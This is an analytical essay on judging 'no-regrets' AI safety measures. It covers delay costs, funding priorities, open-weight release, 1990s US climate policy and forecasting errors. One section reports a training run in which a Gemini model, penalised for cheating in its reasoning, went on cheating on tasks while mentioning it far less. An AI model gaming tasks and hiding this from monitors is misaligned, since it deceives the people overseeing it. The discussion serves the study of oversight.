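About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in roughly 15 million more deaths, or about 0.2% of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. For an 11-day delay, the threshold would be about 0.006 points.

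This leaves out lost income, which would strengthen the case against waiting, and the interests of future generations, which would strengthen the case for it. It also assumes every day of delay postpones the cures by a day. OpenAI's September pause probably postponed them by less, because other companies carried on. A short pause is therefore easy to justify if people use it to make AI safer. A pause of several years would have to reduce the risk much more.

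### Ranking investments by the scarcest resource

When money is plentiful but something else is not, a funder should rank investments by what they add for each unit of the scarcest resource:

score = added value / units of the scarcest resource used

For a small foundation, that resource may be money. For a rich donor, it is more likely to be qualified researchers, and for an AI company, it may be computing power or managers' time. The funder should also subtract any harm from capability spillover before dividing.

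The illustrative figures from the regret example show how much this can matter. With a 5% probability of loss of control and no severe accidents, reliability training has an expected net benefit of 30, and research on concealed goals has one of about 17. Suppose companies would do 90% of the training without help but only 20% of the research, researchers are the scarcest resource, and spillover is negligible.

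| | Reliability training | Research on concealed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net benefit | 30 | 16.9 |
| Share that would happen anyway | 90% | 20% |
| Added value | 3 | 13.5 |
| Researcher-years needed | 5 | 10 |
| Added value per researcher-year | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The donor should choose the research, although the training looks almost twice as good in the first row. The research is now the better choice if the probability of loss of control is above about 3.1%, down from 7.6%. But if the research needed more than about 22 researcher-years, the training would be the better choice again.

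A company deciding whether to do its own reliability training should, unlike the donor, count the full 30, because nobody else will train its model if it doesn't. That gives the training a score of 6 per researcher-year, so the company should do it first. The donor can still be right to fund something else, even if both agree on every number in the table.

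## Where the no-regrets idea stops working

The donor and the company in that example choose differently, but both trust the same numbers. They assume that they know whether each investment helps or harms in each scenario and that the scenarios will stay relevant long enough for the money to do some good. Either assumption can fail, and a list of no-regrets measures can disappoint people even when both hold.

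### Measures that help in one future and harm in another

Some measures do substantial good in some scenarios and substantial harm in others. The standard example is open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. If AI is a normal technology, open release gives more defenders good tools, lets outside researchers study a strong model, and makes it less likely that everyone depends on one company's flawed system. But if the model is dangerous, its developer can no longer monitor it, switch it off or take it back.

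In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the compromises policymakers tend to seek when experts disagree are "unlikely to work" here, because superintelligence and human misuse of AI call for opposite defenses. They say that people would have to unite and put AI under central control to defend against a superintelligence, but would have to keep power and resources spread out to defend against terrorists, hackers and exploitative companies that use AI, which often means making strong AI easier to get. They make exceptions for transparency, which helps in both cases, and for research funding, which a government can divide between the two.

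In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that each view is a consistent account of how technology affects society, so a plan that borrows from both may make sense under neither. They also admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

The example below uses invented values for open release and tight restrictions on AI to show when a compromise fails. It assumes that their effects can be added together.

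| Policy | Ordinary harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 60 | −400 |
| Half as much open release | 30 | −200 |
| Tight restrictions | −50 | 300 |
| Equal parts of both | 10 | −100 |
| One part release to 1.2 parts restriction | 0 | −40 |

Halving the amount of open release halves the harm but doesn't remove it. Mixing release with restriction doesn't work either, because any mixture with enough restriction to break even in the loss-of-control scenario loses value in the other one. But if the restrictions were worth 400 instead of 300 in the loss-of-control scenario, one part release to 1.1 parts restriction would be worth 5 in one scenario and 40 in the other. In general, some mixture is positive in both scenarios only if the product of the two gains exceeds the product of the two losses. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore making a claim about the sizes of these effects,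 which nobody has measured. In practice the measures also undo each other, since restricting access to a model achieves little once anyone can download it.

The AI Futures Project calls the dilemma over open models a strawman. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and it thinks few safety groups do, if any. It expects companies' private systems to become dangerous long before open ones, so it would start with rules for companies and international treaties. It thinks these rules would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment, and would help open projects compete. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes a society better at responding to shocks. It points out that a government would find it easier to tighten sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

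This is a good answer for now, but it mostly postpones the choice. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by at most a few months, so "long before" may not be very long. A government could use those months to see whether private models of a given ability cause trouble, and discourage open release at that level if they do. Narayanan and Kapoor are ready to change course, but that would affect only future models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

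### A list that is good but not enough

A government can adopt many measures that each pass the no-regrets test and still fall far short of what is needed if the risk is real. American climate policy around 1990 is the best-documented case.

In November 1989, the United States agreed with other industrialised countries that carbon dioxide emissions should stabilise "as soon as possible" and that it was time to investigate numerical targets (White House, 1989). European governments then pressed for specific targets and dates in the planned climate convention, but the United States refused, largely because of the projected economic cost, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The United States instead proposed voluntary action based on a "no regrets" policy of programmes that were "useful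 in their own right". The 1992 convention asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 but didn't bind them to do so.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming* reported that the administration promoted its strategy with a colourful brochure about cleaner air, energy savings and restored forests. The strategy also counted other greenhouse gases that existing agreements already covered, and critics at the time saw this as a way to draw attention away from carbon dioxide. *Too Cool on Warming*, a 1990 Christian Science Monitor editorial, contrasted the administration's hard work on a new clean air law with its refusal to cap carbon dioxide on the grounds that too little was known.

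The first American plan under the convention appeared in December 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (2009) describes it as an estimate of emissions plus a list of existing activities, mainly research and voluntary programmes. Much of the plan relied on an energy law that Congress had written largely in response to Iraq's takeover of Kuwait, and lower emissions were a "bonus" of many of that law's programmes. This approach was politically convenient because neither President George H. W. Bush nor President Clinton had to ask Congress for new powers.

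The individual measures may well have been worthwhile. A National Academy of Sciences panel had estimated in 1991 that, with the right policies, the United States could cut or offset its emissions by 10% to 40% of their 1990 level at low cost or even a saving. But the plan did not require anyone to achieve that. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States and other countries failed to meet the convention's goals, which led to negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol and its mandatory limits. The United States signed the protocol, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

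Defenders of small steps can reply that small steps make larger ones possible. The National Security Archive (2026) credits the elder Bush's early action, and his administration's part in creating the convention and the IPCC, with laying the groundwork for Kyoto. Setting targets didn't guarantee success either. By 1995, according to Hecht and Tirpak, Japan expected its carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to be 3.1% above the 1990 level, and Canada expected to miss its target. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for AI. They expect even the policies that both camps support to be very hard to carry out, and see little hope for radical measures if governments can't manage the easier ones. That is a strong reason to start with no-regrets measures, but not to offer them in place of a target.

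In the regret example, a funder who bought both reliability training and monitoring would gain 120 in the loss-of-control scenario, if the benefits added up. A pause, the best option in that scenario, would gain 800. The two purchases together provide only 15% as much, even though both pass the test.

Scenario scrutiny can reveal such a shortfall. The AI Futures Project accepts that a small measure doesn't have to change a scenario's outcome by itself, but says the measure's supporters should then state how likely it is to matter and how much they had to alter the scenario to make it matter. A funder could write a scenario in which the whole list of no-regrets measures is adopted. If it still ends in catastrophe, the list needs a further commitment, such as conditional pacing, that takes effect if the danger grows.

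### An improvement that hides the problem

Some measures produce better figures immediately but make later oversight harder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcut-taking. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent there. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

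The model's finished work was evidence against this. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating itself also rose by 26%, from 100 cases to 126, for example, then the number of cases the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

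OpenAI's researchers had produced the same effect on purpose in 2025 when they penalised a model's "bad thoughts". Google's case is more worrying in one respect, because nobody intended it. A penalty like this takes little effort to add and seems to work at once, so it could easily end up on a list of no-regrets measures. A company that used it would miss some dishonest work in the ordinary-harm scenario, and in the loss-of-control scenario it could lose one of its few ways of learning what a dangerous system intends.

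Developers may not have a test to reveal the damage. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

The best reply is that this mistake is avoidable. The run was small and wasn't part of any product. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, and the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Developers can therefore penalise bad results and leave the reasoning alone, as Google says it now does. As a further check, a funder could have inspectors judge the finished work without reading the model's account of it.

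### Forecasts that expire

An investment can be judged no-regrets only in the scenarios that someone considered, and recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen.

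| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
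| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd had expected faster progress than most people but still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Todd blames two errors. The first was guessing halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was misreading low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

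A planner who based scenarios on the full range of expert opinion in early 2025 would probably have left out what happened in mathematics the following year. An investment could have looked worthwhile in every one of those scenarios without being tested against what actually happened. Adding a faster scenario takes little effort, and the record suggests that planners should include at least one that most experts consider too fast.

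Slow agreement also has drawbacks. If AI's software skills keep doubling every seven months, as Fist and colleagues estimate, a committee that takes two years to agree will write rules for systems about eleven times as capable as those it started with. Some options will also be gone by then, because somebody has released a model or because AI systems can defeat the technology for verifying a treaty.

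The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of Covid-19 and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this relied on unproven assumptions and that the world usually changes slowly. The group argues that governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late. But it also mentions false alarms, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. One correct alarm isn't enough to establish how often acting early is worthwhile.

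The strongest counterargument is that someone can be wrong about AI's test scores and still be right about its danger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society gradually even if its abilities improve quickly, so they don't think a breakthrough should count against their view. The lack of large effects on GDP and jobs is consistent with this. They also cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. It was "eerily accurate" about the technology of the following years but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects. A government that rushes to meet a supposed deadline could end up with a permanent rule that addresses the wrong problem.

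The economy's slow adoption of AI is less reassuring about dangers inside AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else. A funder can account for both points by setting an expiry date for every no-regrets classification and repeating the analysis sooner if AI passes a milestone the scenarios placed years away. If an option may disappear, negotiators should also decide in advance what will happen if they don't agree in time.

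### When one of the losses is permanent

Suppose a measure gains 10 in each of nine scenarios and loses 1,000 in the tenth. It succeeds in 90% of the scenarios, but the total is −910. A planner who counts only successes, as Mengesha and colleagues did with their "no-regret" rule, can overlook this net loss. That mistake matters even more if the loss is permanent, as extinction would be, than if society can recover from it, as it can from a recession.

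Permanent losses also make a good record misleading. If a policy has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that it does so within 50 years is about 40%. Until the disaster happened, the policy would look successful at every annual review. The AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world where people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. It supports measures that help everyone, but where safety conflicts with other goals, it would give heavy weight to the possibility that handling this risk is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

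The usual objection is that a large enough loss can justify anything, however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 0.008 lives, which hardly matters. But if extinction also prevents 10^30 future lives, the expected loss is 10^18 lives, and preventing it takes priority over funding every hospital in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it is also uncertain whether AI policies would help or harm. If a pause had a tiny chance of preventing extinction and a tiny chance of causing it, the expected benefit and harm would both be enormous, and the calculation would depend on which of two wild guesses was larger.

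The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty about a risk doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war a less speculative risk than catastrophic misalignment, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, although there is no precise model of that either.

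This reply works for risks that informed people put at a few per cent, but not for an argument that relies on one chance in a trillion. Counting only people alive today can separate the two cases by limiting the stakes. In Jones's spending model, which does this, spending is justified when the risk exceeds about 0.24% but not when it is one in a million. Extinction still counts as far worse than any ordinary disaster, but a remote chance of it no longer outweighs everything else. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations will find the limit too strict, though it is easier to defend to taxpayers who don't share that view.

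Safety measures can cause permanent losses too. If a government put all advanced AI under the control of a few people, later governments or voters might be unable to undo it. A planner should therefore identify the irreversible losses in every scenario, including any that the precautions cause.

### Four questions for any "no-regrets" claim

Suppose a company says that publishing the weights of its new bug-finding model is a no-regrets measure, because defenders everywhere will be able to repair their software. A reader can test the claim with four questions:

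1. **Compared with what?** Publishing the weights is better for defenders than keeping the model private. It may add little if the company could instead give them free access through its own servers, where it can still watch for misuse.
2. **In which scenarios?** The company has described one in which defenders use the model faster than attackers do. It should also describe one in which attackers are faster, and one in which the model has goals its makers didn't intend.
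3. **At whose cost?** The company gives up some sales. If attackers benefit, the largest bills go to hospitals, small firms and others who are slow to install repairs, and none of them took part in the decision.
4. **For how long?** Anyone can keep the weights and retrain them, so the claim has to remain true for as long as the model is useful to anyone, including attackers with better tools than exist today.
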